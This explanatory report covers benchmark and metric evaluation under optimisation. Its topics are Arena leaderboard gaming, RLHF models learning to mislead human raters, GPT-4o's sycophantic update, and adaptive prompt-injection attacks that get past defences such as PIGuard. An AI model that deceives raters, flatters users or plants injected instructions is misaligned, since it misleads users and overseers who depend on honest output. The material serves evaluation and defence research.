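Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, converts its visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that reward models use, on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400) )

The platform picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that rates models in the same way, points out that a gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes between the two. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's. A's predicted win rate against C is then 76%, even if nobody has compared them.

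Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Arena's default ranking has corrected for this since May 2025, but the correction has the same limitation as AlpacaEval's length control.

The top ratings are very close together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, gives the general ranking for the first week of September. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points, based on 27,189 votes. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other, so voters would prefer the first to the tenth only about 52% of the time.

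### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model on the site under code names and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

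A company that tests several models and releases the top scorer is using best-of-n, with whole models in place of drafts. To see how much this helps, the team submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Two versions of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred one version.

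LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also objected to Singh and colleagues' simulation of how much private testing raises a score. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said the original plot depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

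Both sides had commercial interests at stake. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### How much the best of k scores exaggerates

LMArena's figure is about right for the part of the gain that is pure luck. If a model meets equally good opponents in n votes, its share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of wins corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard deviation of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

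Now suppose a company submits k identical copies and reports the highest score. With m(k) again standing for the expected highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, the reported score is too high by

m(k) × 347/√n

| Identical copies | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 27,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 3 points |
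| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 5 points |

Thirteen points would have lifted the 20th-place model in the September 2026 ranking to about 8th with no change in quality, even though the scale runs past 1,500.

This advantage fades as new votes arrive, because the winning copy's early luck doesn't carry over to them. If the platform pools the old votes with the new, 2,000 new votes reduce the 13 points to about 8, and 24,000 reduce them to between 1 and 2. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. That helps, but most of the exaggeration would remain when the label came off. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that starting again with only new votes would remove it entirely.

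Real companies test versions that differ from one another, though. Suppose that the 27 versions also vary in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will then score about 24 points above the average version, and about 17 of those points will remain as more votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena's position, treats this lasting gain as harmless because helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

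That defence works only if voters' favourite version is also the best one. New votes come from the same kind of visitor, so they correct for luck but not for tastes the visitors share. If one of the 27 versions wins because it flatters people, it will keep winning as new votes come in.

LMArena had also answered that companies can't simply report their highest score, because it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, because a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. The policy also hides the scores of the versions that did badly, which would help outsiders judge how reliably the company builds good models.

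Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word the next month. The team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions whose answers an LLM scores.

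| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain did not carry over to MMLU, which suggests that the model had improved on Arena's kind of question but not in general. LMArena pointed out that no person voted in this test. The objection is fair because training can easily exploit an LLM judge, and the experiment can't distinguish better answers from answers that merely score well with its judge.

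### Votes, questions and entrants

People can also manipulate the votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this offline on a stored set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes moved many models up two or three places, and adding up to 10,000 moved some up by as many as 20.

The number of votes required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a similar shift on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, might take around 100,000. But *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million old votes on 129 models and found that adding hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. The total number of votes is probably a poor guide by itself to how many a shift takes. Fleisig and colleagues found that models were easiest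 to move when several others ranked just above them, and that models near the top were harder to move partly because they had already received more votes.

Two other weaknesses don't require dishonest votes. The rating counts every comparison equally, regardless of topic, so a model rises if many people ask about something it does unusually well. In the stored data, skewing the questions this way moved some models up 15 places. A model's rank also depends on which other models take part. If a new entrant loses to one model but beats that model's rivals, it widens that model's lead. Adding copies of existing models could raise a model by up to 15 places, and combining the two effects raised one model by 45.

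Hays and colleagues found a simpler reason to enter copies, which holds even if every voter is honest and the rating model is exactly right. Each copy gets its own votes and so its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies have equally good models and enter one each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters ten copies while the others still enter one each, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%. In simulations based on Arena's published ratings, one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more.

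### Human raters after training

Careful human judgment might seem safer than anonymous votes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested it on two tasks where they could check the truth. (Theirs is a different team from the Wen, Lou and colleagues who compared reward models.)

In the first task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it by PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes.

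In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model wrote programs. A pilot study showed that raters usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers approximated their judgment by rewarding the model for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as two raters agreed with each other (0.63) and more closely than actual correctness did (0.49).

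Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
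|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The first row shows something close to a ranking inversion. Each question had two possible answers, so a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The raters were wrong less often than that before training and more often afterwards.

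The raters spent slightly longer on each program after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Models rewarded for actual correctness instead did improve, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This makes it fairly clear that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The trained models had learned to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one written after training passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The one written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but a rater could easily find its fault.

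These models were small and are now well out of date, and the raters had limited time. The correct answers for the passages came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit. The study therefore shows that hurried human judgment can fail when models are trained against it, with unhurried human judgment as the trusted check. Most human feedback is hurried. The study didn't test whether unhurried judgment would hold up under the same training.

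### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

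According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the new version because of the evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

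The testers' impressions had the smallest sample and the vaguest result, but they were the measure that turned out to be right. The user trial was a weak check because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers, so it was likely to repeat the reward's mistake. The testers' impressions were less closely related to what OpenAI had trained the model on. Still, a single episode can't show that such impressions are generally the better metric, especially since nobody publishes accounts of updates that made testers uneasy and turned out fine.

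The raters in Wen and colleagues' study wanted to find the right answer and got it wrong, whereas ChatGPT's users may have reported quite accurately what they liked. But OpenAI cared about more than what users liked, and giving them more time or training wouldn't have made their feedback measure the rest.

### When the order survives

The best evidence that leaderboard rankings can hold up comes from image recognition, where thousands of researchers tuned their models to the same tests for about a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced the new ImageNet test set mentioned earlier, on which accuracy fell but the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and period and giving labellers the same instructions. They also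 made a new test set for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

They split the fall in accuracy into three parts:

fall = effect of tuning to the old pictures + effect of harder new pictures + chance

Chance could account for only about one point, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures. To separate the other two, the team compared older models with newer ones. Newer models had been through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost more. They lost less. On ImageNet, the results lay close to the line

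new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points. A model that scored 70% on the old pictures would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%, so a lead of 10 points grew to 11. The team could also recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new pictures. Harder pictures are therefore the likelier explanation, and ten years of competition seem to have produced real progress.

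The best-of-k calculation helps explain why tuning did so little damage. The original ImageNet test used 50,000 pictures, so an accuracy score has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Choosing the best of a thousand equally good models would exaggerate its accuracy by only about 0.6 points. The models that Recht and colleagues tested covered a much wider range. The leader scored 82.9% and AlexNet 56.5%, and some older methods scored lower still. The order did change where scores were close. The models ranked first and fourth on the old pictures, 0.4 points apart, ranked third and first on the new ones. On Arena, by contrast, luck can add 13 points to a score, and only 15 points separate first place from tenth.

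The kind of error matters even more than its size. Tuning can raise a classifier's score by fitting it to the particular pictures in the test, and a new set of pictures removes that advantage. The classifier can't change the stored labels, but a chatbot can influence the voter who judges it, and an agent that can edit its own test can change its score even more directly. A fresh sample scored in the same way will contain these flaws too, because they lie in how quality is judged. If some shortcut had earned credit under ImageNet's original labels, it would probably have earned credit under the new ones, and Recht and colleagues' comparison would have looked just as reassuring.

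The computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes more generally from results like these that a benchmark's ranking can be sound even when its scores are not. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. He has also studied an important exception, when some developers prepare their models for the type of task in a test and others don't.

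Suppose that without practice, model X would score 60% on a mathematics test and model Y 65%, and that practice with this type of question adds 10 points. If only X's developer provides this practice, X leads 70 to 65. No test question has leaked, and a new set of similar questions would give the same misleading order. Hardt and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before testing it, which here restores Y's lead, at 75 to 70.

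There is some evidence that letting models adapt to a task before testing them makes their rankings more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed considerably when the models took the tests without adapting first, and agreed much better after each model had adapted to the task.

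Giving every model the same practice on a benchmark doesn't correct for the tasks the benchmark leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, argue that a developer who knows which tasks a leaderboard contains has good reason to concentrate on them and neglect others that users care about. The overall ranking could then be wrong for most users even if every score is accurate for its task. Equal practice doesn't fix flawed scoring either, because if a shortcut is enough to earn a high score, the practice may teach it to every model.

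## How should a metric be tested against an agent that adapts?

The most direct test is to optimise outputs for each candidate metric separately, with the same budget, and have a trusted grader judge the results. If the metrics rank differently by those grades than they did on the fixed sample, the static evaluation was a poor guide. Few researchers have run the whole test on metrics of output quality. Security researchers have run parts of it for years on defences against attackers, and many of the rules below come from their work.

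### Setting up the test

The tester first defines the target quality and chooses a trusted check, which for the tax company is the accountant's grade. The agent must never see the check's results. Nobody should use them to tune the agent or decide when to stop training, because the agent would then be optimised against the check too.

Like the judges in red-teaming tests, a trusted check can make more mistakes on one metric's outputs than on another's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula that applies to any check that labels outputs as bad:

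reported rate = share of bad outputs caught × true rate + share of good outputs wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 20% of the answers selected by metric A are bad, compared with 15% of those selected by metric B, and the check catches 90% of the bad answers in both cases. If the check also wrongly flags 2% of A's good answers and 12% of B's, perhaps because B's are oddly worded, it would flag about 20% of all A's answers and 24% of all B's, making B look worse than A. The company therefore needs a second, slower check on a sample of answers from each metric.

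The next step is to state what the agent wants, what it can do and what it knows. This rule comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers can fool with tiny changes to a picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A random number drawn afresh each time meets both conditions, but a hidden grading prompt may not, since the null models that topped AlpacaEval could do well without the exact prompt. The tax company could assume that the agent wants a high score, can write 1,000 drafts per question and sees the numerical score of each draft.

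The agent then optimises for each metric separately, from the same starting model and with the same budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens unequal comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, and argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates make this mistake. An attack that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so a success rate over 392 tries can't be compared with a rate over one try.

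Selecting from equal numbers of drafts may not apply equal pressure, as the translations selected with COMET22 suggested, so it is safer to also report the distance from the starting model.

Finally, the accountant grades the winning answers without knowing which metric chose them. The batch should include some unoptimised answers, to show whether optimisation helped. The tester repeats everything with fresh drafts and at several budgets. Smaller budgets need little extra computing, because the best of 10 drafts can come from the same pool as the best of 1,000. However, the accountant has to grade the winners at each budget.

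### From raw grades to Kendall's tau

Suppose the company has four candidates, A to D, and makes five runs for each, with ten questions per run and 1,000 drafts per question. The table gives the accountant's average grade for the winning answers in each run. All the figures are invented.

| Metric | Pairwise accuracy on fixed sample | Accountant's grades in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
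| A | 0.90 | 2.1, 3.0, 2.4, 2.9, 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.84 | 3.8, 3.5, 3.3, 3.7, 3.2 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.78 | 3.0, 2.7, 3.3, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.70 | 3.6, 3.4, 3.9, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.6 |

The static order is A, C, D, B and the adaptive order is B, C, D, A. Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for a complete reversal, and on average 0 for unrelated orders. Four metrics make six pairs. Only C and D keep their order here, and the other five pairs reverse, so tau is (1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67.

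To see how much of this is luck, the company can repeat the following thousands of times: draw five runs at random from each metric's five, allowing repeats, and recalculate tau. B and C are so close that they swap places in about a fifth of these samples, which moves tau to −0.33. The company should resample the fixed set of answers in the same way, because the static order is uncertain too.

Even a precisely measured tau is weak evidence when there are only four metrics. If the two orders were unrelated, tau would have a standard deviation of

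√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

for n metrics, which is 0.49 for four metrics and 0.16 for twenty. One random order in six would give a tau of −0.67 or lower. The reversal between A and B is much firmer. All five of B's runs beat all five of A's, which would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The company can therefore be fairly sure that A is the wrong choice at this budget, although tau alone wouldn't establish it.

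The next table adds two smaller budgets. Unoptimised answers average 2.9.

| Metric | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| D | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Tau with the static order | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The static order is exactly right for 10 drafts but badly wrong for 1,000, so a single tau means little without the number of drafts it applies to. Plotting each metric's grades against the number of drafts would show that A, C and D are past their peaks by 1,000 drafts, while B is still improving. A company that doesn't know how many drafts it will use next year might choose C, which is never more than 0.2 below the best metric at these budgets.

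The unoptimised answers are a useful baseline. A metric that gave every answer the same score would be impossible to game, and selecting answers with it would yield 2.9 at every budget. It would beat A at 1,000 drafts even though it is useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

### The cross-test matrix

A cross-test matrix shows how an agent's output scores on the other metrics when the agent optimises for one. The matrix below uses invented numbers for the same four metrics at 1,000 drafts.

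| Agent optimises for | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Score from D | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| B | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| D | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

Every metric overrates the answers it selected, A by 2.3 points and B by 0.6. A and D also overrate the answers the other selected, so a company that selected with A and checked with D would see a score of 4.6 for answers the accountant grades at 2.6. B would be a far better check on A. Kovacs and colleagues found this kind of shared bias among translation metrics.

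B's low score for A's answers doesn't show that B is robust. As with the label audits, only an agent that targets B can test that.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a real matrix of this kind, with language models in place of metrics. In their benchmark, one model attacks another that is doing a job such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets. The attacker controls part of the text the defender reads and wins if the defender's output breaks a fixed rule. They saved the input sequences from 62 successful attacks and replayed each one three times against each of the three defenders.

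| Attack first succeeded against | Success on Claude Opus 4.6 | Success on GPT-5.4 | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini, but attacks found against Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. The difficulty of a fixed attack set for a given model therefore depends on which models the attacks were found against. In this set, 38 of the 62 attacks came from battles with Gemini. When all 62 were replayed, they succeeded 61% of the time against Gemini and 11% against Opus. Excluding the attacks found against each model lowers these rates to 40% and 3%, though the order of the three models stays the same. Replayed attacks failed about a third of the time even against their original defender, so a single run per attack would be unreliable.

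### Adaptive tests of defences

Most of the recent adaptive tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. Developers often choose a defence against this the same way they choose a metric, by its results on a fixed set of examples.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. It uses five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones, which revise their text after seeing how the defended agent responds. The worst case for each defence is the highest success rate of any attack, taken separately for the fixed and adaptive groups. With an agent based on the small open model Qwen3-4B, this worst case averaged 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8%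 for the adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 points higher for the adaptive attacks than for the fixed ones.

Part of that rise comes from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so the team picked 40 on which a simple attack had already worked without a defence. The undefended Qwen agent serves as a rough control, and its worst case also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. Compared with that agent, the average defence removed about half of the risk from fixed attacks and about a quarter of the risk from adaptive ones.

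The change in ranking is easier to interpret because all the defences faced the same cases within each test. The table gives average success rates across attacks, so lower is better.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed attacks | Qwen, adaptive attacks | Llama, fixed attacks | Llama, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
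| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

PIGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, was the best of the seven defences against fixed attacks and the worst against adaptive ones, on both models. Under adaptive attack it did no better than having no defence. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through several times as many fixed attacks as PIGuard but only about half as many adaptive ones, so the two defences clearly switched order. Comparing PIGuard with PromptGuard, another classifier, is closer to comparing two metrics. Their order also reversed, but the adaptive gap was only five or six points on 40 cases,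 which could be chance.

He and colleagues don't calculate tau, but their averages give about 0.20 for Qwen and −0.05 for Llama, so the static order barely predicted the adaptive one. Much of this mismatch comes from PIGuard, without which tau would be about 0.7 for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama. With only seven defences, unrelated orders could also produce a tau anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. With worst cases instead of averages, tau for Qwen is 0.49.

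A defence can also have a low attack success rate and still be useless, like the metric that gives every answer the same score. Under fixed attacks, the Qwen agent completed 25.5% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard and 44.5% with no defence. He et al. therefore report task completion alongside attack success.

#### One ranking or many?

Jain's benchmark tests whether a single ranking exists under adaptive attack. Three models each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, with five battles for each combination of attacker, defender and scenario, or 945 in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and retained memory of earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%.

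The scenarios disagreed about which defender was safest. Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings. In this case each scenario ranks the three defenders, and

W = spread of the defenders' rank totals / largest possible spread

where spread is the sum of squared distances from the average total. If all 21 scenarios agreed, the totals would be 21, 42 and 63 and W would be 1. Random rankings would give about 0.05 on average. Jain and colleagues reported 0.21 in their ICML abstract, and their later full text, with revised counts and a correction for ties, gives 0.13. Either figure means very little agreement.

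Fifteen battles per defender and scenario would produce some disagreement by chance, so the team repeated the largest differences with 60 battles per defender. In a scenario about protecting a previous user's password, attackers beat Opus 30 times, GPT-5.4 6 times and Gemini 3 times. In one where the attacker claimed false authority over a paper's review scores, they beat Opus 0 times, GPT-5.4 once and Gemini 26 times. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The safest model depends on the task, and an overall ranking mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

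The order of Opus and GPT-5.4 also changes with the number of rounds and the scoring rule. After 10 rounds Opus had lost slightly more battles than GPT-5.4, and after 15 rounds slightly fewer. Opus is ahead under the main scoring rule, but a broader rule that searches the whole output for forbidden text gives 48 successes against Opus and 34 against GPT-5.4. None of these differences is statistically firm, so the two models are best treated as tied.

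### Robust metric or weak adversary?

Good results after optimisation can mean that a metric is robust or that the agent was too weak to find its flaws. Researchers have often judged a defence robust when the attack used to test it was weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed how to get past 13 published defences for image classifiers, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for language models. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

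The simplest check is whether the agent raised the proxy score. If it didn't, it hasn't tested the metric, whatever the accountant thinks of its answers. The tester can also include a control metric known to be breakable, such as one that mainly rewards length. If the agent's answers don't get longer when it targets that metric, its success or failure against the other metrics is little evidence of how robust they are.

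Carlini and colleagues list similar checks for attacks. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as any standard attack, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard one. Giving an attack more freedom should never make it less successful, and an attack with no limits on what it may change should always succeed.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of an adversary that fails the first of these checks. In its general protocol, the attacker knows the defence's rules, and the tester measures successful attacks, completed tasks, requests for user approval and extra computing. The protocol also states in advance what each result would mean. The paper applies this protocol to the defence Progent, which checks every action an agent takes against a set of permissions.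 A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the paper's adaptive attack on the defended agent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

An attacker who could use either attack would succeed at least 4.2% of the time, and choosing the better attack for each group of tasks raises that to 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In one of their three groups of tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so that group couldn't show whether Progent helped. Three runs gave almost identical averages, but all used the same eight user tasks per group, so the variation between runs measures the agent's randomness and not the uncertainty from choosing those tasks.

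#### Raising the budget

Results at several budgets show whether the agent's success rate had levelled off by the end of the test. In Jain's benchmark, the share of successful battles across all defenders was 0.3% after one round, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. The share was still rising at the fifteen-round limit, so none of the final rates is an upper limit on what the agent could achieve.

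The way attack success rises with more attempts can also indicate how much vulnerability varies between cases. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every case were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some cases are much harder to break than others. The Stanford textbook recommends estimating this variation, because the success rate at a single number of attempts can't show it.

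Giving an agent more attempts may not be enough to test a metric well. Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies with one that couldn't, giving each 15 attempts per battle. The attacker with a history won 13 of 36 battles, and the one without won none. An evaluator who draws a thousand independent drafts therefore tests a metric less severely than one whose agent learns from each score.

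#### Using several attackers

Testing with a single attack can give a misleading ranking. Against the Qwen agent with DataSentinel, one of He's six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time, which would put DataSentinel level with Sandwiching near the top. Another succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 27.5% against Sandwiching. In Jain's benchmark, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also used three times as many battles, which explains some of the gain.

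Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and concluded that people have to adapt attacks to each defence by hand. Because this takes human effort, an equal budget is hard to define. If a team spends two weeks attacking metric A and an afternoon attacking metric B, B will look more robust. The tester should record people's hours along with drafts and training steps, and preferably assign each metric to someone who has no reason to want it to pass.

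A metric can slow an agent down without stopping it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that if an attack works equally well on two defences but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the slower one is no more robust. That is true when the attacker has plenty of time, but a company that will never generate more than a hundred drafts can still benefit from a metric whose flaws take a million drafts to find.

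### Does the score reward honesty?

Training an agent against every candidate metric is expensive, and today's models may not try to deceive even when it would benefit them. A cheaper test compares the scores that an honest and a dishonest agent would receive. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) develops such a test for scalable oversight, the problem of having a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI.

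They measure the agent score difference. An AI first argues for the true answer to a question, and the judge gives that answer a probability p(true). Separately, the AI argues for a false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability p(false). Then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A positive difference means the honest agent scores higher.

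Earlier studies compared oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. The paper's best counterexample is a method in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would believe the agent with probability 1 whether its answer was correct or incorrect, so the agent score difference would be 0. The method's accuracy depends entirely on the agent's current behavior, and training for a high score would not reward the agent for continuing it.

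The team tried four kinds of oversight on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. They used a variant of the score that runs from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate: two agents argue for opposite answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No help: the judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Single argument: the judge reads one agent's case | 1.23 |
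| Consultancy: the judge questions one agent | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Judges did much worse after questioning a single agent (consultancy) than with no help, because the conversation made them easier to mislead. Debates also rewarded honesty more when the agents were more persuasive, while consultancy showed no consistent trend.

The tax company could test its metrics the same way, by asking the chatbot for its best honest answer and its most convincing wrong answer to each question, then comparing their scores under each metric. This shows which way a metric pushes an agent, but not how far the agent will go. It also relies on current models to imitate deception well on request. Averaging the results can hide rare questions on which lying scores much higher than honesty, and an adaptive agent would look for those questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work measure the worst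 case.

### Objections to adaptive testing

An adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the damage. If the agent finds answers that the accountant grades at 2.6, the company knows that quality can fall at least that far, but a stronger agent might find worse answers. An untried attack could also reverse the ranking by pushing B's 3.6 below A's result. The test therefore ranks metrics only for the stated agent and budget, and a guarantee against all agents requires a mathematical proof.

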